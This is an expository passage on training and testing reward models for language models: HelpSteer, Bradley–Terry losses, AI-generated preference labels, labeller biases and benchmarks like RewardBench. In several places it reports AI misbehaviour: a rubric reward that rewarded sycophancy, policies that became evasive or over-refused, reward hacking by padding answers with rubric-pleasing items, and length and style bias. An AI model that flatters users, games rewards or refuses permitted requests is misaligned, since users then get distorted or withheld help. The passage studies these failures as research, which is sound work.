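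HelpSteer2 is an odd dataset for teaching a reward model a zero point shared across prompts, because its average rating is nearly the same whatever the prompt. Only about 2% of the variation in its helpfulness ratings lies between prompts, compared with about 24% in HelpSteer, where some prompts got better answers than others. The two datasets differ in raters, responses and procedure, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could not separate their effects.

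### From five outputs to one reward

For training a policy, the *HelpSteer2* team combined three of the outputs into what they called a goodness score:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

A response rated 3, 3 and 4 on these scales scores 1.95 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 6.15, while one rated 3.5, 2.5 and 4 scores 2.275 + 2 + 1.8 = 6.075. The first scores higher because the weights favour correctness, although people found the second more helpful overall. Such reversals should be uncommon in this data, where helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94. But optimising a policy against this score favours such cases, because half a point of correctness adds more to the score than half a point of helpfulness.

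The team chose the scale weights that best separated better from worse responses on RewardBench's prompts, without asking the raters how much each scale should count. *HelpSteer2-Preference* also used RewardBench, trying every weight from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each of five outputs, about four million combinations. These models' RewardBench scores therefore partly reflect the search for weights.

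The outputs can be combined into one number in other ways. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) averaged them equally in some experiments and in others trained a small gating network on preference pairs to set the weights. On HelpSteer2's scales, the plain average has the drawback of rewarding verbosity as much as correctness.

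### Does a verbosity output keep length out of the quality score?

Verbosity has no weight in the goodness score, but *HelpSteer2* argued that predicting it still helps, because a reward model that must predict verbosity separately can learn to distinguish length from quality.

Adding a verbosity output to the head doesn't necessarily remove length bias from the helpfulness score. Each output has its own column of weights and its own squared error, so if the base model's features stayed fixed, the best weights for helpfulness would be the same with or without a verbosity output. If raters gave longer answers higher helpfulness ratings, the helpfulness output would learn to do the same. A verbosity output can make a difference by changing the features while the base model trains. The developer can also give it a negative weight so that the reward subtracts length, which the goodness score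 doesn't do.

HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 both have verbosity ratings, but a five-output head on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8 on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2 and only 66.1 after training on HelpSteer. A verbosity output was evidently not enough to make a good reward model. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.26 in HelpSteer and 0.06 in HelpSteer2. The square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in helpfulness that verbosity can account for in a straight-line fit, fell from about 6.5% to 0.4%. The correlation between helpfulness and length in characters also fell, from 0.20 to 0.08. Most of the link between length and quality was therefore gone from the data before any head trained on it, which may explain the gain that the HelpSteer2 team credited to the separate output. HelpSteer2 also had more raters and more varied responses, so not all of the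 22.7-point difference is due to length.

Removing the verbosity output is a more direct test. On Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a head that predicted only helpfulness scored 93.0 on RewardBench overall, and a head that predicted all five scales scored 92.4. On the part of RewardBench that pits good chat answers against great ones, the helpfulness-only head scored 84.2 and the five-scale head 85.5. Neither difference is large enough to show that the verbosity output helped or hurt.

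Clean ratings don't guarantee that a reward model will ignore length and style either. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues tested the most accurate model from *HelpSteer2-Preference* on RM-Bench. When the better response was also longer or more heavily formatted, the model picked it 92.2% of the time. When the worse response had those advantages, the model picked the better one only 48.0% of the time, slightly below chance. A verbosity output can't explain this failure, because the model had none, and length barely predicted helpfulness in its training data. Zhang and colleagues also found that ODIN, a correction that gives length a separate head, raised gold reward modestly under best-of-n but lowered it under PPO.

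### The matched comparison of 2024

Until late 2024 it was unclear which loss was better, because the datasets for each had different prompts and responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* then collected comparisons for the same responses that people had already rated. Converting the ratings into pairs would have been cheaper but would have lost information, because labellers consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

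Wang and colleagues trained every version on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and tested it on RewardBench:

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Regular Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then regular Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then margin Bradley–Terry | 93.0 |
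| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry, then helpfulness regression | 92.2 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch are 0.3 points apart. Wang and colleagues concluded that label format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels, including the strength of a preference. The scaled loss did 1.2 points better than the other two losses, which is consistent with that conclusion.

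Training the head on ratings first and then on comparisons worked best. Regression on the ratings gives the head sensible scores between 0 and 4, which the comparisons then refine. In the opposite order, the head starts regression with scores between about −35 and 5, which must be compressed into the rating scale, so the regression loss is very large at first. The gain from the second stage also depended on the new comparison labels. When the researchers used pairs derived from the old ratings instead, the model scored 92.9, no better than with regression alone. They then raised the score from 93.7 to 94.1 by moving the model's weights further in the direction the second stage had moved them, which put it ahead of more than 140 models on the leaderboard of 1 October 2024.

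These gaps are small for a test with 2,985 prompts, where the sampling error on a score near 93 is about half a point. The team also trained each version with three learning rates and reported the checkpoint that scored best on RewardBench itself, which favours whichever version varied most. They trained policies with the 94.1 model but not with the separate regression and Bradley–Terry models, so the comparison shows which loss ranks pairs better but not which produces the better policy. By 2025 the same team called RewardBench "no longer relevant" for top reward models, because the best exceeded 95% and formatting revealed the preferred response in some pairs.

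### What later models use

In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang and colleagues dropped the regression stage and trained a scalar head with scaled Bradley–Terry alone. Other developers have mostly done the same. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list the training signals of 15 released models with a head. Ten learned only from pairs, three only from ratings and two from both. Seven of the ten belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, though, so the consensus is weaker than the count implies. Pairs are also easier to obtain in bulk than careful ratings on several scales, so the trend isn't strong evidence that regression produces worse scores.

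Zhang and colleagues used both losses by training two heads together on one base model, a scalar head for pairs and a multi-output head for ratings. The pairs and the ratings can come from different prompts and responses, and a single pass produces all the scores. On Mistral 7B, the rating head scored 66.0 on RewardBench when it trained alone on HelpSteer2, and 79.9 when it trained beside a head with 40,000 pairs. The scalar head also improved, rising from 64.2 to 71.0 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma when a rating head shared its features. The pairs improve the features that the rating head uses, and the ratings add distinctions that a preference label leaves out. An 8-billion-parameter version trained on 20,000 rated responses reached 90.4, the same score as ArmoRM, an earlier model of the same size trained on 585,400.

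People supplied all the labels in the three HelpSteer datasets and in the 2024 comparison. The *HelpSteer* team considered using GPT-4's ratings in 2023 but rejected them, partly because nobody understood their biases well and partly because OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to build competing models. Zhang and colleagues, however, trained a rating head on AI feedback, using 240,000 responses rated by GPT models instead of HelpSteer2's 20,000 human-rated responses. Trained alone, this head did better than the human-rated version on Mistral 7B (76.3 against 66.0) but worse on Gemma 2B (50.6 against 55.8), where it was close to guessing.

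## Getting labels from AI models, and the preferences they bring

The head that Zhang and colleagues trained on GPT models' ratings did better than the one trained on human ratings with one base model and worse with another. One likely reason for this uneven result is that AI feedback covers several procedures. A language model can choose between two answers, rate answers on a scale, write a good and a bad answer on request, or check labels others have published. These procedures produce labels that differ in how closely they match people's choices and in which unwanted preferences they pass on to the reward model.

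### Choosing between two answers

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback as a way to train an assistant to avoid harm without human labels about harm. The only human guidance on harm was a list of 16 principles in plain English and a few worked examples. An assistant already trained to be helpful first criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers using the principles, and the team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites. That model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A second language model, the labeller, received the conversation, one principle drawn at random and the two answers as options (A) and (B).

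The labeller doesn't have to write anything. The researchers read off the probabilities it assigns to "(A)" and "(B)", rescale them to add up to one, and train the reward model on the result. If p is the probability for A and Δ is the gap between the two scores, r(A) − r(B), the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

The loss is lowest when Δ = ln(p/(1 − p)), so a label of 0.6 gives a target gap of 0.41 points and a label of 0.99 gives one of 4.6. Soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. But when the labeller reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, as they do with generative reward models, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. To fix this, the team clamped these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so no pair could have a target gap above 0.41 points.

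The reward model learned from 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by AI and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by humans. Crowdworkers judged the resulting policies less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained on human labels for both. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the AI labels. The team had asked its earlier human labellers to choose the more harmless response, which probably rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". The crowdworkers who judged the finished policies were told to prefer replies that explained the objection, so part of the difference comes from the change in instructions. Policies trained on the AI labels for too long became harsh, or added "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts.

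Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran a cleaner test by changing little except the labeller. They had Google's PaLM 2 Large compare pairs of responses that people had already compared. They then trained one small reward model on each set of labels, and a policy against each reward model. All figures in the table are percentages, and people's choices are treated as correct.

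| Task | AI labels that match people's | Accuracy of reward model trained on AI labels | Accuracy of reward model trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | 78.0 | 74.2 | 79.3 |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1 | 67.8 | 76.0 |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1 | 69.7 | 72.1 |

The 78% is higher than the rate at which people agreed with each other, which was 73% to 77% of the summary pairs. But the researchers measured it only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident, which are presumably easier.

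The reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate on all three tasks, yet the policies trained with them were no worse. The starting model for summarisation was a PaLM 2 Extra Small fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. People preferred the AI-labelled policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, and the human-labelled policy's 73% of the time. When they compared the two policies directly, they preferred each equally often. In harmless dialogue, people rated 88% of the AI-labelled policy's responses harmless, against 76% for the human-labelled policy. Part of the accuracy gap arises because the human-labelled reward model was trained on labels from the same source as the test labels.

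Label quality depended heavily on the size of the labelling model. Agreement with people on summaries fell from 78.0% with PaLM 2 Large to 73.8% with Small and 62.7% with Extra Small. The wording of the instructions mattered less, although adding eight worked examples to a detailed prompt cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

Some of the error arises later, when the reward model learns to imitate the labeller. Lee and colleagues tried training a policy without a reward model, having the labeller rate each summary from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. People preferred this policy's summaries 60% of the time to those of a policy trained through a reward model with the same labeller, or 56% after an adjustment for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model loses some of the information in the labels, and that it goes out of date as the policy's responses move away from those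 the reward model was trained on.

### Rating answers in bulk

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to rate answers on a scale that open-source developers could not have afforded with human raters. The dataset covers 63,967 instructions, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. The pool included several sizes of the same model family, so that a family's style would appear in both good and bad answers and predict quality less well. GPT-4 read the four answers together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each score and giving a reason for each rating. This produced 255,864 rated answers, about twelve times as many as in HelpSteer2.

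A reward model built on Llama 2 13B and trained only on these ratings picked the response humans preferred in 66.8% of pairs, averaged over four human-labelled datasets. Adding three human-labelled datasets to the training data raised the average to 71.0%, but almost all of the gain came on test sets from those same three sources. On the fourth, which neither version had trained on, accuracy was 65.1% without the human labels and 65.2% with them.

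To check GPT-4 directly, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs. Ties were allowed, so guessing would produce agreement 33% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with a given student 59.7% of the time on average, while the students agreed with each other between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4 could replace one student as well as another student could. It matched the students' majority verdict in 68.6% of cases.

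### Writing the better answer on purpose

Two answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes it hard for a labeller to choose between them. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) avoids the comparison with a method called reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation. A model answers each prompt twice, with a note in brackets beside the assistant's name that asks for, say, a harmless response the first time and a harmful one the second. The first answer is automatically labelled as the better one. The two notes differ by as few words as possible, so that the answers will differ in harmfulness and little else.

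The researchers compared reward models trained on these pairs with ones trained on a labeller's choices, using 2,000 human-labelled pairs for the comparison. The same raw pretrained Llama, with either 7 or 30 billion parameters, produced the data for both methods.

| Source of the training labels | Harmlessness accuracy (%) | Helpfulness accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model choosing between answers | 35.6 | 60.6 |
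| 7B model writing contrasting answers | 52.4 | 64.4 |
| 30B model choosing between answers | 45.7 | 66.2 |
| 30B model writing contrasting answers | 55.9 | 66.7 |

A harmlessness accuracy of 35.6% is far below chance. The 7B labeller's choices contained information about harm, but they tended to favour the more harmful answer. Reversing every verdict of the reward model would have given an accuracy of 64.4%. Using contrasting answers raised accuracy to 52.4%, which is still hardly better than guessing.

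The advantage also shrinks as the labeller improves. Yang and colleagues had the model relabel their contrasting pairs by comparing the two answers, then trained a second set of policies on the new labels. With GPT-4 judging harmlessness, the policies trained on the original labels won 86.0% of comparisons with the second set when the labeller had 7 billion parameters, and 54.6% when it had 30 billion. At the larger size, relabelling was slightly better for helpfulness and clearly better for story outlines.

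The procedure doesn't check that the intended winner is the better answer. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) raises this objection because the model may misunderstand the note and sampling is random, and it adds a step that scores each pair. Asking for a helpful answer may also change other things, including length. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the raw Llama answered "An alkaline battery", while the policy trained with RLCD wrote more than 120 words.

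### Correcting published labels with a few people and many models

By 2025 tens of millions of preference pairs were available online, many with AI labels, and it was hard to know which to trust. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

Their first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. People labelled a "gold" set, using search engines to check facts and language models to run code, but made the final decisions themselves. Several language models labelled a larger "silver" set. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones to find its mistakes. For each mistake, the pipeline fetched up to eight similar unlabelled pairs for the next round. It also fetched some for correct predictions if the reward model was unsure, such as four for a prediction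 made with 60% confidence and one for a prediction made with 90%. When the language models labelled these new pairs, their prompt included similar gold pairs with the human verdicts.

No one labelled pairs by hand in the second stage. A pair stayed in the dataset if the prediction of the first stage's best reward model matched its published label. Language models judged the remaining pairs. As a further check, the team used another reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. This method is cheap, but it can miss a bias that the reward model shares with the published labels.

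To compare labelling methods, the researchers trained reward models on the resulting data and averaged their benchmark scores. Filtering by people raised the average by 2.3 points, while filtering with language models alone raised it by 0.1, even though the team combined the judgements of several strong models. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the average by 0.9 points compared with having them label without examples.

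A separate experiment suggests that much of the human advantage came from the tools. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when people also had a language model's notes on what a good answer would need, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and AI assistants as well.

The final 8-billion-parameter reward model, built on Llama 3.1, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. It was also much less sensitive to style. On RM-Bench, it picked the better response 97.0% of the time when that response was more elaborately presented, and 86.5% of the time when the worse response was more elaborately presented. The best model from *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored only about 48% when the worse response was more elaborate. When Liu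 and colleagues reversed the labels on the discarded pairs and added them to the training data, the average rose to 88.6, which suggests that many of those pairs had been mislabelled rather than being nearly equal in quality.

### How a labeller's habits reach the head

A reward model with a regression head scores one answer at a time, and its input doesn't include the order in which the labeller saw the answers. If the labeller tends to prefer whichever answer comes first, this bias adds noise to the labels, but the model can't learn it as long as the developer shuffles the answers. The model can learn a labeller's preference for a certain length, formatting or phrasing, because these are properties of the answer itself.

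Lee and colleagues measured position bias by showing each pair of summaries in both orders. PaLM 2 Large picked the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, in 18% of pairs, compared with 21% for Small and 56% for Extra Small. In these cases, Large nearly always favoured the first summary and the smaller two the second. The usual remedy is to average the probabilities from the two orders. If a labeller gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the label becomes 0.6. These models date from 2023, and since the bias fell with size, current labellers probably have less of it.

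In the same study, training on AI labels lengthened short summaries about as much as training on human labels did. The starting model's summaries averaged 132 characters, compared with 161 for the policy trained on human labels and 164 for the one trained on AI labels. The people who judged the summaries also favoured longer ones. After an adjustment for length, the win rate over the starting model dropped from 73% to 61% for the policy trained on human labels and from 71% to 59% for the one trained on AI labels.

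Self-preference, a labeller's tendency to favour text that resembles its own, is harder to isolate. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback and was also one of the 17 models that wrote them. If it rated its own phrasing more generously than people would, the reward model could learn to treat that phrasing as a sign of quality. The agreement rates with the students cannot rule this out, because they pool answers from many models. However, a model can improve even when it judges its own output. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments on helpful dialogue, the labeller was the model that the policy started from, and people preferred the trained policy 66% of the time.

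The clearest difference between AI and human judges in these studies is that AI judges can make the same mistakes as each other. Cui and colleagues trained a policy on their reward model and compared it with other chatbots on three sets of prompts. GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the students, by majority vote, judged the same 266 pairs of answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each judge preferred the trained policy.

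| Judge | AlpacaEval | Evol-Instruct | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' majority | 78.5 | 68.1 | 46.3 |
| GPT-4 | 83.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.1 | 59.6 | 73.5 |

GPT-4's average over the three sets (67.3%) was close to the students' (64.3%), but its figure was about 15 points higher than theirs on UltraChat and 11 points lower on Evol-Instruct. Claude differed from the students in the same direction as GPT-4 on every set. Each set has at most 100 pairs, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. If the pattern is general, combining models from different developers will not remove the errors they share, which could help to explain why Liu and colleagues gained so little from doing it. On reasoning questions, an expert who worked out the right answers got results close to the students' and unlike GPT-4's.

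### Sycophancy in a reward based on written principles

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which written principles did not keep a labeller's habits in check. The researchers gave three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) the full constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Each model ranked several answers to a prompt by picking the one that best fitted the constitution, then the best of the rest, and so on.

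To find out what these rankings rewarded, the team turned the constitution into a rubric, a list of 329 behaviours with a scoring scale for each, and used the 89 that varied enough in the experiments or that the team wanted to adjust. The same model that ranked the answers also scored them on every item. The reward is then a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = β₁φ₁(x, y) + … + β₈₉φ₈₉(x, y)

where φ₁ to φ₈₉ are the item scores and the β values are weights fitted to the rankings. The fit assumes that the probability of picking an answer from those remaining is proportional to e^r, which for two answers is the Bradley–Terry model. Mathematically this resembles an ordinary linear head. The difference is that a head on Llama 3.1 8B weights 4,096 numbers that have no names, whereas here a developer can look up the weight on, for example, overstating certainty.

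One of the items was sycophancy, meaning changing a judgement to suit the user. Because praise may be deserved, the grader obtained a fresh answer to the same request with the user's opinion removed, and scored how far the original had moved towards what the user wanted to hear. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the weight fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive, so sycophancy raised an answer's reward. Qwen's weight was close to zero and GPT-OSS's was negative, so the fault came from Gemma rather than the constitution.

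Gaebler and colleagues corrected the reward in two ways. They subtracted a penalty for sycophancy and for its opposite, contradicting the user to appear independent. They also refitted the weights under a sign constraint, so the rankings still determine how much each item counts but cannot give a desirable behaviour a negative weight or an undesirable one a positive weight.

To test the penalty, the researchers built a pool of answers to each prompt, selected the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on the selections. The model then rated poems and mathematical solutions from 1 to 5 after the user said they liked or disliked the work. As the penalty grew, the difference between the two ratings shrank substantially for all three models, also on written arguments, which were not in the training data. The difference did not disappear, partly because the sycophancy scores contain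 errors. The sign-constrained reward gave similar results.

In a second experiment, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS also chose between two job recommendations for a person with a male or female name. Between 52% and 58% of their choices fitted gender stereotypes, compared with the 50% expected if they ignored the name. The team then made the labels more biased by reversing a growing share of the choices that did not fit the stereotypes. As the bias in the labels grew, policies trained with ordinary reward models gave more stereotyped recommendations, for films as well as jobs. Policies trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric has an item for treating people differently by gender, but none that records which gender benefits, so the fitted weights cannot directly express the stereotype.

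Neither result shows that a rubric would withstand reinforcement learning. The researchers only selected answers from fixed pools, so no policy could learn to exploit the rubric. Lambert's textbook describes rubric rewards as a recent extension of AI feedback to tasks without checkable answers, and those in use have weaknesses. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports how edits to a model's answers to 300 clinical cases changed the reward. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward considerably. When the reward is the sum of a rubric's criteria, a reminder to stay hydrated can add as much to it as a correct decision about how urgent a case is, and the reminder is much easier for a policy to produce.

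### Cheap labels against shared errors

The main argument for AI labels is cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that they cost less than a tenth as much as human labels in 2023. AI labels are also quicker to change. When Bai and colleagues found their policies too accusatory, they rewrote some of the principles and generated new labels. A team relying on people would have had to brief its labellers again and repeat the work.

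The consistency of AI labels is a more doubtful advantage. Suppose 22% of a labeller's choices are wrong. If the mistakes fall at random, the best-fitting score gap for a typical pair is ln(0.78/0.22), or 1.27 points in favour of the better answer, and more labels make the estimate more reliable. If they all fall on pairs where the worse answer is longer, the head can fit them by rewarding length, and more labels only reinforce the error. Some of the mistakes made by different people cancel out, but a single model repeats its own across the entire dataset.

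Human labellers share errors too. Human labels probably taught Anthropic's earlier models to be evasive, and Gaebler and colleagues cite earlier research in which human judgements favoured responses that agreed with the user. Gemma's preference for sycophancy is therefore an error that people make as well. Still, the people who wrote the principles would not have endorsed it, and in an ordinary reward model it would have affected the single score without being identified.

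More data doesn't make up for bad labels. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a reward model trained on an extra 12 million unfiltered pairs was no better than the original. Combining human and AI labels may not help either. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, its policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, against 74% with human labels alone, a difference within the margin of error. AI labels benefited more when human verdicts guided the labelling itself, as in the Skywork pipeline. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues recommend treating the judgements of trained human experts as the gold standard.

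## Testing a reward model before using it

A developer can test a reward model before training any policy on it, and the tests are quick to run. Malik and colleagues report that an average 8-billion-parameter model takes about eight minutes to complete RewardBench 2. Private tests on the developer's own data take even less time, not counting the time spent on labelling.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs, and the length rule

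The basic test uses held-out pairs, which are labelled pairs of responses that the developer kept out of training. The reward model scores both responses in each pair, and the pair counts as correct if the preferred response scores higher by any margin.

Guessing gives 50%, but that is too low a floor. If labellers tend to prefer longer answers, a rule that always picks the longer one beats guessing without any model at all. Here are eight invented pairs, each from a different prompt:

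| Pair | Words in preferred answer | Words in rejected answer | Score of preferred answer | Score of rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 90 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 240 | 150 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 120 | 60 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 310 | 200 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 150 | 140 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 70 | 210 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 90 | 260 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 110 | 130 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

The reward model ranks six of the eight pairs correctly (75%), one more than the length rule, which gets the first five right (62.5%). The model is right on all five pairs where the preferred answer is longer, but on only one of the three where it is shorter. It picks the longer answer in seven of the eight pairs, so it may have learned little besides length.

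Eight pairs are far too few to test a reward model reliably. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 75% accuracy, that is 15 percentage points with 8 pairs and 1.4 with 1,000.

### Score and length within one prompt

Accuracy depends on which pairs are in the test set. A more direct check for length bias is to collect several responses to each of many prompts, compute the correlation between score and length within each prompt, and average the correlations.

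Suppose four answers to one prompt have 50, 100, 150 and 200 words and score 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.5. The correlation between length and score is 0.92. Four answers to a harder prompt have 250, 300, 350 and 400 words, and their scores follow the same pattern but are 3 points lower. This can happen because a Bradley–Terry model can add any constant to all the scores for a prompt without changing its predicted preferences. The correlation for the second prompt is also 0.92. If the developer pools the eight answers, the correlation becomes −0.70, so the model appears to prefer shorter answers even though it strongly favours longer ones within each prompt.

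A positive correlation between reward scores and length is not necessarily a fault, since longer answers may be better. The developer needs people's ratings of the same responses for comparison. If length has a correlation of 0.1 with people's ratings and 0.6 with the scores, the reward model favours length more than people do.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

To separate length from quality, a developer can take a response y, change one feature to get y′, and compute

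Δ = r(x, y′) − r(x, y)

averaged over a few hundred responses. The scale of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary, so it helps to divide Δ by the typical spread of scores among ordinary responses to one prompt. If repeating a sentence raises the score of the short bread answer from 0.4 to 0.7, and ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 0.6, the repetition is worth half a standard deviation.

The public benchmark RM-Bench tests how sensitive a reward model is to subtle changes in content and how robust it is to style, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). ReWordBench, also public, adds typos and paraphrases to existing prompts and responses.

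It is hard to change only one feature of an answer. Adding a heading, for example, may make a long answer easier to read, which would justify a small positive Δ. Changes that should not affect the reward, such as repeating a sentence, are easier to interpret. A Δ near zero also applies only to the feature the developer thought to vary, so it does not prove that a correction has worked.

### Responses from the policy to be trained

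In all the tests so far, the responses may come from models quite unlike the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* points out that during training the reward model scores only the policy's own responses to the training prompts, so accuracy on other text can be misleading. A test can avoid this problem by sampling several responses per training prompt from the policy, having people or a stronger judge compare them, and measuring accuracy on those pairs. The spread of the scores also matters, because a policy-gradient method has little to learn from if the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the policy's responses, even if it ranks them accurately.

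In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) also examine which ranking mistakes would affect training. Policy-gradient methods favour responses that score above the average of the policy's own responses to the same prompt. A bad response that scores below this average will usually not become more likely, even if the reward model ranks it above a better one. Their harm-aware accuracy therefore counts a pair as correct if the rejected response scores below the preferred response, that average, or both.

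Suppose a reward model scores the preferred response −0.2 and the rejected one 0.1. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't if the policy's responses average 0.5, because training would make neither response more likely. If they average 0, it does count this as a mistake, because training would make the rejected response more likely.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

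No reward model can predict every label, because people disagree. If a share p of people prefer the first response in a pair, the best possible prediction matches a randomly chosen person with probability max(p, 1 − p), and two randomly chosen people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair were equally contested, about 84% of labellers would prefer the same response in each pair, and a perfect reward model would match 84% of individual labels. If labellers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, a perfect model would match only 73%. A perfect model's accuracy lies between these two figures, so InstructGPT's reward model, at 72.4%, was at most about 12 points below it.

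For ratings on a scale, the usual measure of agreement is quadratic-weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

D_observed is the average squared difference between two raters' ratings of the same response, and D_chance is what that average would be if the ratings were paired at random. Raters who are four points apart therefore add 16 times as much disagreement as raters who are one point apart. Wang and colleagues reported kappa for *HelpSteer2* at three stages:

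| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

When the ratings were first collected, raters' squared disagreement about helpfulness was more than half of what chance would produce, and by the end it was about a fifth. Some of the drop came from better rating, as the team clarified how the guidelines applied to edge cases, such as whether coherence should take earlier turns of the conversation into account. Its contractor also removed the work of raters who often disagreed with others.

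The rest of the improvement in agreement came from discarding ratings. Suppose three people rate a response 4, 4 and 1 for helpfulness, and two extra raters, added because of the gap, give it 4 and 3. The team keeps the three ratings that agree most, which are all 4s, so agreement becomes perfect. The person who gave it 1 may have been careless, or may have been the only one to notice a false claim. Finally, the team dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters can disagree because their preferences differ, as well as because of misunderstandings.

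Removing pairs that people disagree about makes the training data cleaner, but it also makes a held-out set drawn from the same data easier. A reward model that scores well on the remaining pairs may do much worse on the contested prompts that were removed, and a policy will receive both kinds of prompt.

### RewardBench

*RewardBench* (2024) turned held-out accuracy into a public test that anyone could run on any reward model. Its 2,985 pairs fall into four categories:

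- Chat pits a bad answer against a good one.
- Chat-Hard pits a good answer against a great one, or against one written to look good.
- Safety checks whether the model prefers a refusal when a request is harmful, and an answer when it only looks harmful.
- Reasoning pits correct mathematics and code against incorrect versions.

The overall score is the plain average of the four category accuracies.

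The scores have bunched near the top. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained Bradley–Terry reward models on Qwen 2.5 Instruct, and they scored 92.0 with 7 billion parameters and 95.2 with 72 billion. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), the best of eleven models scored 93.6, half a point above the next. Models with similar scores can still differ in ways that matter. *Nemotron-Cascade* found that its smaller reward models gave more weight to a response's style than to its overall quality. Policies trained with the smaller models also dropped further on Arena-Hard, an automated chat benchmark, when it controlled for style.

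### When the test labels come from GPT-4

It may also matter who chose a benchmark's correct answers. Wang and colleagues' best *HelpSteer2-Preference* model scored slightly higher overall than Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (94.1 against 93.8) but much lower on Chat-Hard (85.7 against 91.4). Chat-Hard's items come from two older test sets, LLMBar and MT-Bench, and Wang and colleagues split them by who had chosen the correct answers.

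| Part of Chat-Hard | Source of labels | HelpSteer2-Preference model | Skywork model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, manual | People | 76.1 | 78.3 | 2.2 |
| LLMBar, neighbour | People | 88.8 | 89.6 | 0.8 |
| LLMBar, natural | People | 95.0 | 96.0 | 1.0 |
| LLMBar, GPTInst | GPT-4 | 87.0 | 97.8 | 10.8 |
| LLMBar, GPTOut | GPT-4 | 72.3 | 91.5 | 19.2 |
| MT-Bench, hard | GPT-4 | 75.7 | 86.5 | 10.8 |

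The two models score within 2.2 points of each other on the parts labelled by people, and 10.8 to 19.2 points apart on the parts labelled by GPT-4. The Skywork model's lead is plausibly due to its training data, which included a set judged by GPT-4. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the six parts also differ in content and the researchers had an interest in explaining why their own model was behind. But the LLMBar and MT-Bench papers also reported that their tests tend to favour models trained on GPT-4 data.

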